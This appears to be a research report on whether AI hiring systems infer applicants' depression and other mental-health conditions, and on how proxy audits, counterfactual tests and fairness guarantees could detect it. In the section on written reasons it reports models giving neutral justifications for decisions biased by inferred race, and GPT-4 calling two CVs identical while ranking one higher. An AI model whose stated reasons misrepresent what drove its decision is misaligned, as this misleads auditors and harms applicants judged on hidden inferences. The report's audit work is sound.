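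Two other studies extend the finding to more conditions. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* covered 999 consenting patients and found that Facebook language was particularly good at predicting diabetes, anxiety, depression and psychoses. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* used clinically confirmed diagnoses. Its algorithms could identify people with mood disorders or schizophrenia-spectrum disorders from Facebook activity more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. But the study compared healthy volunteers with people who later became ill enough to need hospital treatment, so most job applicants with a psychiatric condition would be harder to identify.

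### When the label gives away the answer

Accuracy depends heavily on how researchers decide who is depressed. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,006 Twitter users who filled in questionnaires about depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They counted types of words in the users' tweets, such as words for negative emotions, and trained a model to predict depression scores from those counts. The model explained only 2.5% of the variation in scores among people it was not trained on.

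They also trained a classifier to sort users into depressed and not depressed. When they used the questionnaire to label users, the classifier's AUC was 0.57. When they instead labeled users as depressed if their tweets contained keywords related to depression, the AUC rose to 0.83. Tweets now determined the labels as well as the predictions, so the classifier could succeed by finding people who tweet about depression, a group that excludes applicants who keep their illness private.

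The signal was not specific to depression either. The model trained on depression scores predicted generalised anxiety slightly better than it predicted depression, explaining 4.1% of the variation in anxiety. Kelley and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found frequent use of "I" among people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and schizophrenia. An employer who noticed frequent use of "I" in a cover letter would have little reason to think of depression in particular.

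Counting words is a crude method, and a modern language model would probably do better, but how much better is unclear. In *Head versus heart*, a study of Facebook posts, the early language model BERT predicted depression with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for word categories. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so this result doesn't show how well current models could do, though they too are limited to the information the text contains.

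Studies in this field often have weak evidence for who has a mental health condition. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published between 2019 and 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions from text. Two-thirds used posts from social media or online forums. In 68% of the studies, researchers either devised their own way to identify a condition, such as searching for keywords, or didn't explain how they had labelled the data. Only 17 studies specified that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. In one popular Reddit dataset, the depressed group consists of users who said they had a diagnosis.

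The reviewers found no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting and knew of no system in routine use. Only 43 of the studies reported any demographic information about the people in their data. Studies with at least one medically affiliated author tended to define disorders more precisely and use better data.

Newer language models don't solve the problem of labels. *Depression subtype classification from social media posts* tested such models on sorting posts by type of depression, but the labels came from single posts rather than from examining the people who wrote them. The models did almost perfectly on postpartum and psychotic depression, probably because those posts mention childbirth or hallucinations. They often confused major, atypical and bipolar depression, which have fewer telltale words.

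### Conversations with a chatbot

People reveal more when they discuss their feelings with a chatbot. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) simulated 240 such conversations. One language model played a user, with a profile from a US health survey, and another played the chatbot. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes of the user. When it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. It correctly inferred current or past mental health conditions in about 92% of all conversations.

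The profiles gave the researchers known answers to check inferences against, which most studies lack, but a model played the users. Although the researchers had told the model to treat personal information as private, 86% of the conversations gave evidence of how depressed the user was, compared with 27% of real counselling transcripts. The researchers conclude that their method probably overestimates how much real users reveal about their mental health. Because they also left in what users said about their own conditions, the study shows what a company could learn from conversations about distress, but not what an employer could infer from a CV.

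GPT-5.4 did less well at judging severity. Its first guess picked the correct level of distress out of three for 65% of users. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, because the researchers chose 80 users from each level.

### Do the results hold for other people?

A model that works for one group may fail for another. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Yu Wang, 2024) reproduces results from a study by Rai and colleagues that trained models on Facebook posts by Black and White people. When a model was trained on White people's posts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with depression among other White people, but only 0.13 among Black people. The correlation among Black people was still 0.13 when the model was trained on other Black people's posts.

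Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) replies that social media is very public, and that Black people with depression may have good reason to express it in more private settings instead. This seems more plausible than a general absence of signs in language, but under either explanation, a vendor that tests its software on one group can't assume it will work for everyone.

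Some of the apparent accuracy in detecting depression may also come from picking up on the writer's age and gender. In *Head versus heart*, age and gender alone had a correlation of 0.25 with depression. Adding BERT's analysis of the posts raised it to 0.32, so the share of variation explained rose from about 6% to 10%. Software that relied on clues to age and gender would tend to flag applicants for being young or female.

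The kind of writing matters too. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* found links between young adults' symptoms and the language of their negative life stories, but not their positive ones. A cover letter is mostly a positive story, so any signs of depression may be weaker there than in a diary or a late-night post.

### Interviews, speech and video

A recorded interview provides more information than text alone. For example, depression can slow a person's speech or flatten their voice. An employer can also ask every applicant the same questions. *Natural Language Response Formats* reports promising results when people describe their mental health in their own words and AI analyses the answers. But these studies asked about depression or worry directly, which an American employer is not allowed to do before making a job offer.

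Researchers who work with speech and video often use the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, which Bleuze and colleagues describe. It contains audio and video recordings of 621 clinical interviews conducted by a person or a virtual interviewer. The participants were US military veterans and Californians who answered online adverts, and 64% of them are labelled as distressed.

The interviews were meant to help diagnose conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, so participants had reason to talk about their symptoms. Job applicants talk about work and try to seem well, and probably far fewer of them are distressed. A system could do well on this corpus by recognising descriptions of symptoms and still fail on a recorded job interview.

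### How many flagged people have the condition?

Even a fairly accurate system will usually be wrong about the people it flags if the condition is uncommon. Suppose that 8% of applicants have depression, and that a system flags 70% of those who have it (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves alone 80% of those who don't (its *specificity*). Among 1,000 applicants, 80 have depression and 920 do not. The system flags 56 of the 80 and 184 of the 920, or 240 people in all:

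P(depression | flagged) = 56 / (56 + 184) ≈ 23%

More than three-quarters of the people it flags don't have depression. It also misses 24 people who do.

This invented system is better than those in the studies above. If its scores were normally distributed, it would have an AUC of about 0.83, the same as Kelley and colleagues achieved when they defined depression by keywords. The table applies the same calculation to the Facebook study, assuming an AUC of 0.69 and the same specificity of 80%. It also applies it to the Twitter classifier that had a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 63% when tested against a questionnaire.

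| System | People flagged per 1,000 | Flagged people with depression | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 240 | 56 | 23% |
| Facebook posts (Eichstaedt and colleagues) | 220 | 36 | 16% |
| Tweets (Kelley and colleagues) | 382 | 42 | 11% |

A flag from the Twitter classifier would raise the probability that a person has depression only from 8% to 11%. An employer that rejected every flagged applicant would turn away more than a third of its applicants, and about 89% of those rejected would not have depression.

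### Why a wrong inference can still harm

Such a system can still do harm if its accuracy is low. If an employer rejects everyone the hypothetical system flags, 184 people lose the chance of a job because they were wrongly flagged as having depression. The ADA's "regarded as" rule may protect them, but they would first have to find out why they were rejected. The employer would also exclude most of the applicants who do have depression, as with the paranoia scale in *Karraker*.

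The same people can also be wrongly flagged repeatedly. If ten employers used ten unrelated systems, each of which wrongly flagged a random 20% of applicants without depression, such an applicant could expect about two false flags if she applied to all ten. If the employers all used the same system and it gave her the same score each time, she would get either none or ten. Some of the people wrongly flagged for depression would have another condition, since Kelley's model for depression detected anxiety at least as well. An accuracy test would count these flags as mistakes, but the employer would still be turning away people who are ill.

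People seem to mind wrong inferences in particular. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. Participants were generally more curious than distressed, but most were uncomfortable with at least one inference, often because it was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Some wanted to correct or delete such inferences. Participants were also less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. The sample was small and included only people willing to share their chat histories, so others may be more worried. Job applicants, unlike these participants, will rarely see what a screening system has inferred about them.

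### Can people tell what they are revealing?

An applicant would have to recognise the clues in her writing before she could remove them to protect herself. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 240 American adults could judge what an AI system can infer from a text. Each participant read four short texts and rated, for each one, how likely an AI system was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text, though the participants didn't know that. The eight attributes were the ones Staab had used, which did not include mental health.

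On average, participants spotted 48% of the attributes that could be inferred, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location (up to 67%) and worst on occupation (as low as 21%). 8% of participants got all four right, and 14% missed all four. They also often thought a model could infer things that it couldn't. On a second score, which gave equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the wrong ones, they averaged 0.58, compared with 0.50 for answering "unlikely" to every question.

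The researchers then told participants which attribute was at risk and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with half of ChatGPT's when it was given the same simple instructions. Most participants paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. Making a detail less specific worked about two-thirds of the time. For example, one text praised what an MBA had done for the writer's career and personal life. One participant hid the exact qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another deleted the mention of a career but left "MBA" in.

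## Can an unstated inference change a decision?

An AI system's guess about an applicant's mental health matters to her only if it changes how she is treated. An inference can affect a language model's decisions without appearing in its output, and the best evidence for this is an experiment on race. The evidence on mental health is thinner. Most researchers have told a model that a candidate is disabled and measured how its output changed. These tests show how a model might use an inference, but not whether it would make one from an ordinary application.

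### Two systems, one rejection

The applicant with the gloomy questionnaire, the flat letter and the two-year gap might apply to two employers and get the same rejection email from both. Each employer's screening system takes about 12 points off her score. The first system deducts half a point for every month missing from her work history. The second uses all three clues to estimate the probability that she has had depression (49% in the earlier example) and deducts a quarter of a point for every percentage point.

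The systems differ in what would have helped her. If she had explained that she spent the two years on a degree, the first system would still have deducted 12 points, because it only counts months. The second would have stopped treating the gap as a sign of depression, lowering the probability to 33% and the deduction to 8 points. A more cheerful letter would have made no difference to the first system and reduced the second's deduction by a point or two.

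Applicants can't run this experiment, because they get one decision and usually no score. The allegation in *Mobley* that Workday's tools use career interruptions and medical leave as inputs is consistent with either kind of system. The ADA's screen-out rule covers both. An employer can fix the first by removing the penalty on gaps, but the second could still infer a condition from the questionnaire and the letter.

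### A formal definition of proxy use

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition meant to separate these cases. They treat a decision system as a program and look inside it for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected trait and can change the program's output if altered.

The main example is the retailer Target, which was criticised in 2012 for using purchases to predict which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. If buying two particular products together reliably indicates pregnancy, a program that sends adverts to everyone who buys both is using a proxy for pregnancy. It would not be using one if it selected customers by products with no overall link to pregnancy, even though someone could have worked out who was pregnant from the same records.

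In a third version, the shop hides what it is doing by also sending the adverts to customers who aren't pregnant and never look at adverts. The people on the mailing list are then no more likely to be pregnant than anyone else. Comparing outcomes would not reveal that the program still works out who is pregnant and acts on it.

To measure the association between an intermediate result X and a trait Z, Datta and colleagues use

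d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X, Z) is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the two together, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It covers prediction in both directions because a large enough set of inputs will predict almost any trait, so a one-way measure would flag most machine-learning models. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the program replaces one person's X with that of someone chosen at random. The auditor sets a threshold for each measure, and a person then judges whether any proxy use detected is acceptable.

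This works less well for mental health, where the associations are weak. Suppose that 20% of applicants have had depression, and that a long gap appears in the CVs of 20% of them and 10% of everyone else. For the gap, d is only about 0.008. For the hypothetical classifier from the previous section, which correctly identified 70% of people with depression and 80% of people without it, d is about 0.09. A threshold that flags only strong predictors would therefore miss a system designed to estimate depression and reject people for it, because its estimates are poor. A threshold low enough to flag every such system would also flag one that only penalizes gaps.

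An auditor could instead test whether the intermediate result matches the system's estimate of the applicant's condition, whether or not that estimate is correct. This test would fit the ADA's "regarded as" rule better, but the auditor would need a way to read the estimate from inside the model.

Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on how inputs map to outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once, so their definition depends on the program's code. Their detection method needs that code, data that record who has the protected trait, and an operator who isn't trying to evade it. They tested it on linear models and decision trees, whose intermediate steps an auditor can list, unlike those of a language model.

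### Changing one cue and comparing scores

An auditor without access to the code can run a *counterfactual audit*, which changes one cue in an application and compares the results. Suppose an auditor copies 500 applications, adding only a two-year gap to each copy. The system passes 200 of the originals and 170 of the copies. Forty applicants pass only without the gap, and 10 pass only with it.

Some of those changes may be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The auditor should also submit the originals twice. If that flips about 10 decisions in each direction, the 40 losses are hard to explain by chance. The auditor should also check whether harmless rewording changes decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that even the models that best recognised strong candidates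 reversed a large share of their decisions when a rewrite left the candidate's competence unchanged.

Cues that come in bundles are a harder problem. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and a system gives these scores:

| Version of the application | Score |
|---|---|
| No gap, lively letter | 74 |
| Two-year gap, lively letter | 73 |
| No gap, flat letter | 73 |
| Two-year gap, flat letter | 66 |

Changing either cue alone in the first version lowers the score by one point, but the applicant with both cues fails. An auditor who starts from that version and changes one cue at a time may therefore conclude that neither cue matters much. A system could behave like this if it penalises people only once its estimate of depression passes a certain level.

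Changing all the cues together would show their combined effect but not which cues caused it. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed gender cues both separately and together. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, varying names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words but keeping the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models then estimated a salary for every version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%.

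In another experiment on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns separately from words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the pay gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Signs of mental illness would be harder to separate in this way because there is no agreed list of them.

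A gap can also mean less work experience, which an employer may legitimately consider. *PopResume* (2026) proposes an audit that separates differences in outcome due to job qualifications from those due to demographic proxies. A career gap counts as both. A partial solution is to give both versions the same number of months in work, with a gap in one and a later career start in the other.

### When the application names a disability

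Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, ran an early audit of this kind on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They took the real CV of a disabled graduate student in computer science and added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student association, each of which named a disability. GPT-4 then ranked the CVs with and without these items for a research job at a software company, ten times for each disability.

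The longer CV was stronger and should have won every time, but it won 15 of 60 comparisons. The researchers also tested a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people, and it did better overall.

| Disability named in the CV | Wins out of 10, GPT-4 | Wins out of 10, customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified disability | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
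| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

With only ten comparisons, the CV that named depression would have won two or fewer about 5% of the time if GPT-4 had chosen at random, though as the stronger candidate it should have won more than half. The result for autism is much harder to attribute to chance. The instructions helped a great deal with deafness but not at all with depression. The experiment tested disclosure, not inference, because the CV named the condition.

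Later experiments also mostly test disclosure. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five fairly small models to choose between three candidates who differed only in whether they answered a question about disability with "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer". All five models most often chose the candidate who said no. The design exaggerates the size of the effect, because a slight preference can decide every case when the candidates are otherwise identical. The question also covered conditions from depression to diabetes, so a "yes" revealed little about mental health.

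The candidates who declined to answer are more relevant to proxies because they disclosed nothing. The models still chose them less often than candidates who said no, and GPT-4o-mini also chose them less often than candidates who said yes. The models may have treated silence as a sign of disability, or simply favored candidates who gave a reassuring answer.

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers about candidates, most of whom were blind or had autism or cerebral palsy. Of the conversations about disabled candidates, 99.7% contained at least one of the stereotypes or other harms the researchers looked for. This is evidence of prejudiced language, but the researchers didn't measure who got the job.

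Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, gave two models the hospital discharge summaries of 450 people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders and asked for suitable jobs. Of Gemini 2.0 Flash's suggestions, 37% were for data entry clerk, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured library work. Gemini's suggestions were also concentrated for 50 patients without a psychiatric diagnosis, with 47% for medical secretary, so the narrow range was not specific to schizophrenia. The prompt mentioned returning to work and accommodation needs, which may have steered the models towards undemanding jobs.

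### Symptoms and career gaps

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing inference by describing fictional people's symptoms without naming a diagnosis. One man, for example, wakes up with a flat, heavy feeling, can't concentrate and feels worthless. The researchers asked language models questions from a US survey on stigma, such as how willing they would be to work closely with him.

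GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. Four of the five models gave unwilling answers when asked about working closely with someone who had the symptoms of schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. None gave stigmatising answers about a person with ordinary worries. The models therefore responded to conditions that nobody had named, but few applicants would describe such symptoms to an employer. Moore and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

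In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) at the online therapy company BetterHelp extended this test to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and looked at the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They found far more stigma in the reasoning than in the final answers. Most models also treated ordinary worries as signs of illness. Opus 4.5 did this less than the others, although it also rated all the models' reasoning, including its own. The tendency was weaker when the researchers didn't ask the models to act as therapists, so it may be weaker in hiring too. If it persists there, a model could draw false inferences about applicants who are just a little gloomy.

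For career gaps, the nearest thing to an audit is *BiasLab* (2026), which tested whether ten models agreed with the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as those without one. All ten leaned towards agreeing, GPT-5.2 most strongly. But a model that agrees with the statement may still mark down a CV with a gap. *BiasLab* also notes that no published study has directly established whether the statement is true.

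None of these experiments gave a model an ordinary application with only indirect signs of mental illness and then measured whether the applicant lost an interview. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), which reviews research on hiring AI, calls disability bias "underexamined".

### When the model has to infer the trait

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran that kind of experiment for race. They took anonymised CVs and added one line saying the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White and of broadly similar standing. Nothing else in the CV indicated race.

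The added line was enough to shift the models' interview decisions in favour of the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, even though the prompts told the models not to discriminate. Across all their experiments, including those that used names, Karvonen and Marks found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models had shown little bias in simpler tests, but bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

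Colleges also differ in region and prestige, so the shift alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. But the researchers also used separate, artificial data to find a pattern in the models' activations that tracked race. When they neutralised that pattern, the difference shrank. It should have changed little if the models had only been reacting to the colleges' prestige, so this is good evidence that the models estimated a trait nobody had stated and used the estimate.

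The same could happen with depression, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. A career gap alone would give a model a much weaker estimate to act on.

### Why written reasons are weak evidence

In the college experiment, Karvonen and Marks had the models write out their reasoning before deciding. The models wrote neutral justifications for the biased decisions and never gave race as a reason.

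This is less surprising given that a language model generates its reasons by the same process as its rating. The reasons can influence the rating only if they come first, and even then nothing in the process makes the model list everything in its activations that affects the rating. Glazko and colleagues even found that GPT-4 ranked one of two identical CVs higher while writing that they were identical.

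An auditor who relies on a model's stated reasons can also miss an effect that is visible in the numbers. In the salary experiment, changing only the name, title and pronouns raised several models' salary estimates, but it rarely changed how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the models' written recommendations. Differences in warmth and assertiveness came mostly from the descriptive words that Keita and colleagues had put into the CVs.

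A model's stated reasons are more useful as evidence when they suggest that it inferred a health condition. GPT-4 wrote that one candidate's focus on diversity and "personal challenges" might detract from the technical side of the job, when the CV had only listed awards and activities related to depression. An employer who sees a remark like that should investigate. But the remark doesn't prove that the inference changed the decision, since the models in the BetterHelp study often wrote something stigmatising and then gave an acceptable answer. An explanation that doesn't mention health is very little evidence either way.

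### Auditing without disability data

Comparing pass rates for real applicants with and without depression would avoid many of these problems, because the auditor wouldn't have to guess which cues matter. But this requires knowing who has depression, and the ADA bars employers from asking before a job offer. They may ask after an offer, but by then the system has already rejected the applicants the audit most needs to count. Kornilov (2025), in *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, points out that New York City's law on auditing hiring software covers only race and gender.

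Kornilov says employers are forbidden to collect the data, which is slightly too strong. Many companies invite applicants to say whether they have a disability, often separately from the CV. But a form with one "yes" box for all disabilities can't show how people with depression fare, and those with an invisible condition have good reason not to tick it.

He argues that auditors can work without diagnoses. He proposes grouping applicants by behaviour, such as how fast they type or how they move around a page, and checking whether some groups do worse. This could reveal that a system penalises an irrelevant habit, but auditors would need other evidence to know whether the habit is related to disability. He also proposes training a second model to guess disability from the first model's scores. That model would still need examples of people whose disabilities are known.

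Accommodation records are a more promising source. Glazko and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Kassier and colleagues examined a hiring assessment that had been adjusted to reduce unequal effects. The study used data on 400,000 people to compare candidates who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who had not, and found that the adjustments worked. But people with depression may have little reason to request a different version of an online test, so these records would miss many of them.

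Vendors could also pay volunteers with confirmed diagnoses to go through the screening process outside real hiring, where Timmons says vendors are free to study disability. If 70% of people without depression pass and 60% of people with depression do, a study with about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The volunteers could submit their own CVs and letters, so the cues would appear in realistic combinations. They would have less reason than real applicants to present themselves well, though a bonus for passing might help.

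A large vendor could afford a study of that size, but rejected applicants could use the findings against it, so vendors have little reason to run one unless the law requires it. Kornilov wants states to extend their auditing laws to cover neurodivergent people.

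## What could a guarantee promise, and what limits it?

A vendor that promises its software "doesn't infer mental health" could mean several things, and an employer that gets one of them may not get the others. Four guarantees cover most of what a vendor could sensibly promise. Equations make it easier to see where these guarantees conflict and why a useful screening system can't always meet them in full.

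### Four guarantees

Let A = 1 if the applicant has had depression and A = 0 if she hasn't. R is the system's internal representation of her application, such as a language model's activations. D is the decision. O is what a person outside the system can see, which may be a written report, a score or only the decision, and K is what that person already knew.

*Absence* means that nobody can predict the condition from the representation:

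P(A | R) = P(A)

*Non-disclosure* means that the visible output reveals little about the condition beyond what the observer already knew:

P(A | O, K) ≈ P(A | K)

*Non-use* means that the condition and its proxies do not influence the decision. If Z is the system's estimate of the condition, or a proxy for it, then changing Z and leaving everything else alone makes no difference:

D(Z = 1, everything else) = D(Z = 0, everything else)

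Datta and colleagues describe this as making a system "simulate ignorance". The system may be able to infer the condition, as long as the inference doesn't affect its decisions.

*Equal effect* means that people with and without the condition get the same outcomes at the same rate, which computer scientists call demographic parity:

P(D = reject | A = 1) = P(D = reject | A = 0)

Each guarantee resembles a legal rule, though none matches it exactly.

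| Guarantee | Closest legal rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Washington's My Health My Data Act, which counts inferring health data as collecting it | The act allows the inference if the person consents |
| Non-disclosure | The ADA's ban on medical examinations before a job offer | The ban allows ordinary questions whose answers reveal a little about health |
| Non-use | The ADA's ban on rejecting someone because of an actual or perceived impairment | The applicant has to prove that the impairment was the reason |
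| Equal effect | The ADA's screen-out rule | The employer may defend unequal outcomes as job-related and necessary |

### Meeting one guarantee and failing another

Absence is the most demanding of the four. If a system decides using only the representation R, and R carries no information about depression, then its decisions can't carry any either, so equal effect follows. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves an approximate version: if even the best possible predictor can barely recover the trait from the representation, any decision rule that uses it must produce nearly equal outcomes for people with and without the trait. Testing one classifier and seeing it fail doesn't show that the best possible predictor would also fail.

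A system can more easily meet one of the other guarantees while failing another. Suppose it takes a few points off the score of every applicant it classifies as likely to have had depression, then shows the employer only the top twenty names out of 5,000. Nearly everyone is missing from the list, so the employer can learn almost nothing about a person's health from their absence. The system meets non-disclosure, but some applicants have lost an interview because of what it inferred about them.

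An employer could achieve equal effect by lowering the cut-off for applicants it believes have had depression until their pass rate matches that of other applicants. This violates non-use, because the employer has to know or estimate who has had depression and deliberately uses that information.

Equal effect doesn't ensure non-disclosure either. In the disguised version of the Target example, customers on the mailing list are no more likely than others to be pregnant. But a friend who knows that one of them doesn't usually ignore adverts can infer that she is pregnant.

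Whether non-use brings equal effect depends on what counts as a proxy. If a proxy is anything even slightly correlated with depression, alone or in combination, a system that avoids all proxies has nothing left that could produce unequal outcomes. But if an auditor sets a threshold that a career gap is too weak a predictor to meet, a rule that rejects anyone with a long gap would pass the test for non-use and fail the test for equal effect.

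### Not naming a condition is not the same as hiding it

The easiest promise for a vendor to keep is that its software will never name a condition. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested in *InferPriv* how much this protects people whose AI assistants handle routine arrangements such as travel and meals. They gave each assistant an invented user's stored history and added three records pointing to one of ten sensitive attributes, such as diabetes, insomnia or financial distress. The assistant then replied to a routine message. Another language model, playing the recipient, tried to guess the attribute from only the message and the reply.

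Three of the five assistants named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases when told to protect privacy. But the recipient's top three guesses still included it 16 to 25 percentage points more often than when the assistant had never seen the sensitive records. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, when it could have asked only whether the room had a fridge.

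These figures count a case as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Still, the researchers counted only tasks that an assistant could complete without acting on the sensitive records, so the leaks were avoidable. A screening system may be unable to avoid a leak, because the decision it has to give the employer can itself be a clue to the attribute.

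### What a rejection reveals

Suppose that 10% of applicants have a disorder, and that a personality test rejects 68% of them and 30% of everyone else, as in the earlier calculation for a gap of one standard deviation. Among 1,000 applicants, the test rejects 68 of the 100 who have the disorder and 270 of the 900 who don't:

P(disorder | rejected) = 68 / (68 + 270) ≈ 20%

P(disorder | passed) = 32 / (32 + 630) ≈ 5%

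Anyone who knows these rates and learns that she was rejected can double their estimate of the chance that she has the disorder, even if the employer never mentioned or considered health.

Publishing the score would reveal more. A score two standard deviations below the average for people without the disorder raises the probability to about 33%. Several rejections can also reveal more than one. If three employers use different tests whose results are independent among people with the disorder and among people without it, two rejections raise the probability to 36% and three raise it to 56%. If they all use the same test and she gets the same score each time, the second and third rejections reveal nothing new.

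An observer with no other information learns nothing about the trait from a rejection only if both groups have the same rejection rate. For such an observer, requiring that a decision not disclose the trait is therefore the same as requiring that it affect both groups equally. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, built a defence on this idea. They measured how well an attacker can guess a trait from a model's predictions by averaging the attacker's accuracy across the groups, so random guessing scores 50%. In the example above, an attacker who guesses that everyone rejected has the disorder is correct for 68% of people with it and 70% of people without it, and so scores 69%. If the employer narrowed the difference in rejection rates from 38 points to 10, an attacker could score at most 55%.

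Aalmoes and colleagues trained models on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, healthcare and photographs of faces. Two standard methods for equalising outcomes also made race and sex harder to infer, with no loss of accuracy beyond what these methods already cause. But their attacker sees only the model's predictions. An employer also has the job application, and equalising the decision does not hide what the application reveals.

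How much of an inference can be attributed to the system's decision also depends on what the observer already knows. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an early study of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Someone who knew a patient's recommended dose and background details could infer some of the patient's genetic markers. But according to Aalmoes and colleagues, later work found that such attacks do no better than guessing the missing fact from general statistics. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) therefore recommends measuring only the signal that the system adds to such guessing.

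This is sensible, but in hiring it makes non-disclosure depend on who learns of the rejection. A manager who has read the applicant's CV may learn little about her health from the rejection, because the score came from the same CV. Another employer who hears only about the rejection learns more. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim non-disclosure for the manager but not for the other employer.

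### What equal outcomes cost

Requiring equal rejection rates would stop a rejection from revealing anything by itself. But it makes a system less accurate if the groups differ in whatever the employer is trying to predict. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the cost. Let b₁ be the share of applicants with the condition who would do the job well, and b₀ the share of the others who would. If the system passes both groups at the same rate, then

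error₁ + error₀ ≥ |b₁ − b₀|

Each error is the share of that group the system gets wrong, either by rejecting people who would do well or by passing people who wouldn't.

Suppose the system passes the same share q of each group, and that shares b₁ and b₀ of the two groups would do well. If q is higher than the share of a group who would do well, the system must pass some people who wouldn't, and if q is lower, it must reject some who would. So it is wrong about at least |q − b₁| of one group and |q − b₀| of the other. Whatever q is, these two amounts add up to at least |b₁ − b₀|.

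For example, suppose that 60% of applicants without depression would do the job well and 50% of those with it would. A system that passes 60% of both groups could be right about everyone without depression, but it would be wrong about at least 10% of those with it. A system that passes 55% of both would be wrong about at least 5% of each group. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups, so the overall error rate can still be small. If a tenth of applicants have depression, the first system could be right about 99% of all applicants.

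The bound assumes exactly equal pass rates. If the employer tolerates a small difference, the minimum falls by that amount. The bound also assumes that someone can measure who would do the job well, which is its weakest assumption in hiring. If the measure is supervisors' ratings and supervisors mark down people with depression, part of the ten-point gap reflects prejudice, and some of the decisions counted as errors are correct. The gap may also reflect a lack of accommodations. If a quieter desk would close it, b₁ would equal b₀ and the theorem would no longer require any loss of accuracy.

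Zhao and Gordon also trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. The researchers trained the model against a second network, which was trained to predict each person's gender from the model's internal representation, and varied how strongly the second network influenced the model's training.

| Training | Difference in prediction rates | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors |
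|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| Fairly strong debiasing | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| Strongest debiasing | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0% |

Removing most of the difference lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The strongest setting made the model considerably worse but barely reduced the remaining difference. All three sums are well above the theoretical minimum, which is 19.7% even for exact equality, so the theorem doesn't explain most of these errors. An employer who cites the theorem as proof that equal outcomes would be ruinous should have to show how much accuracy would actually be lost.

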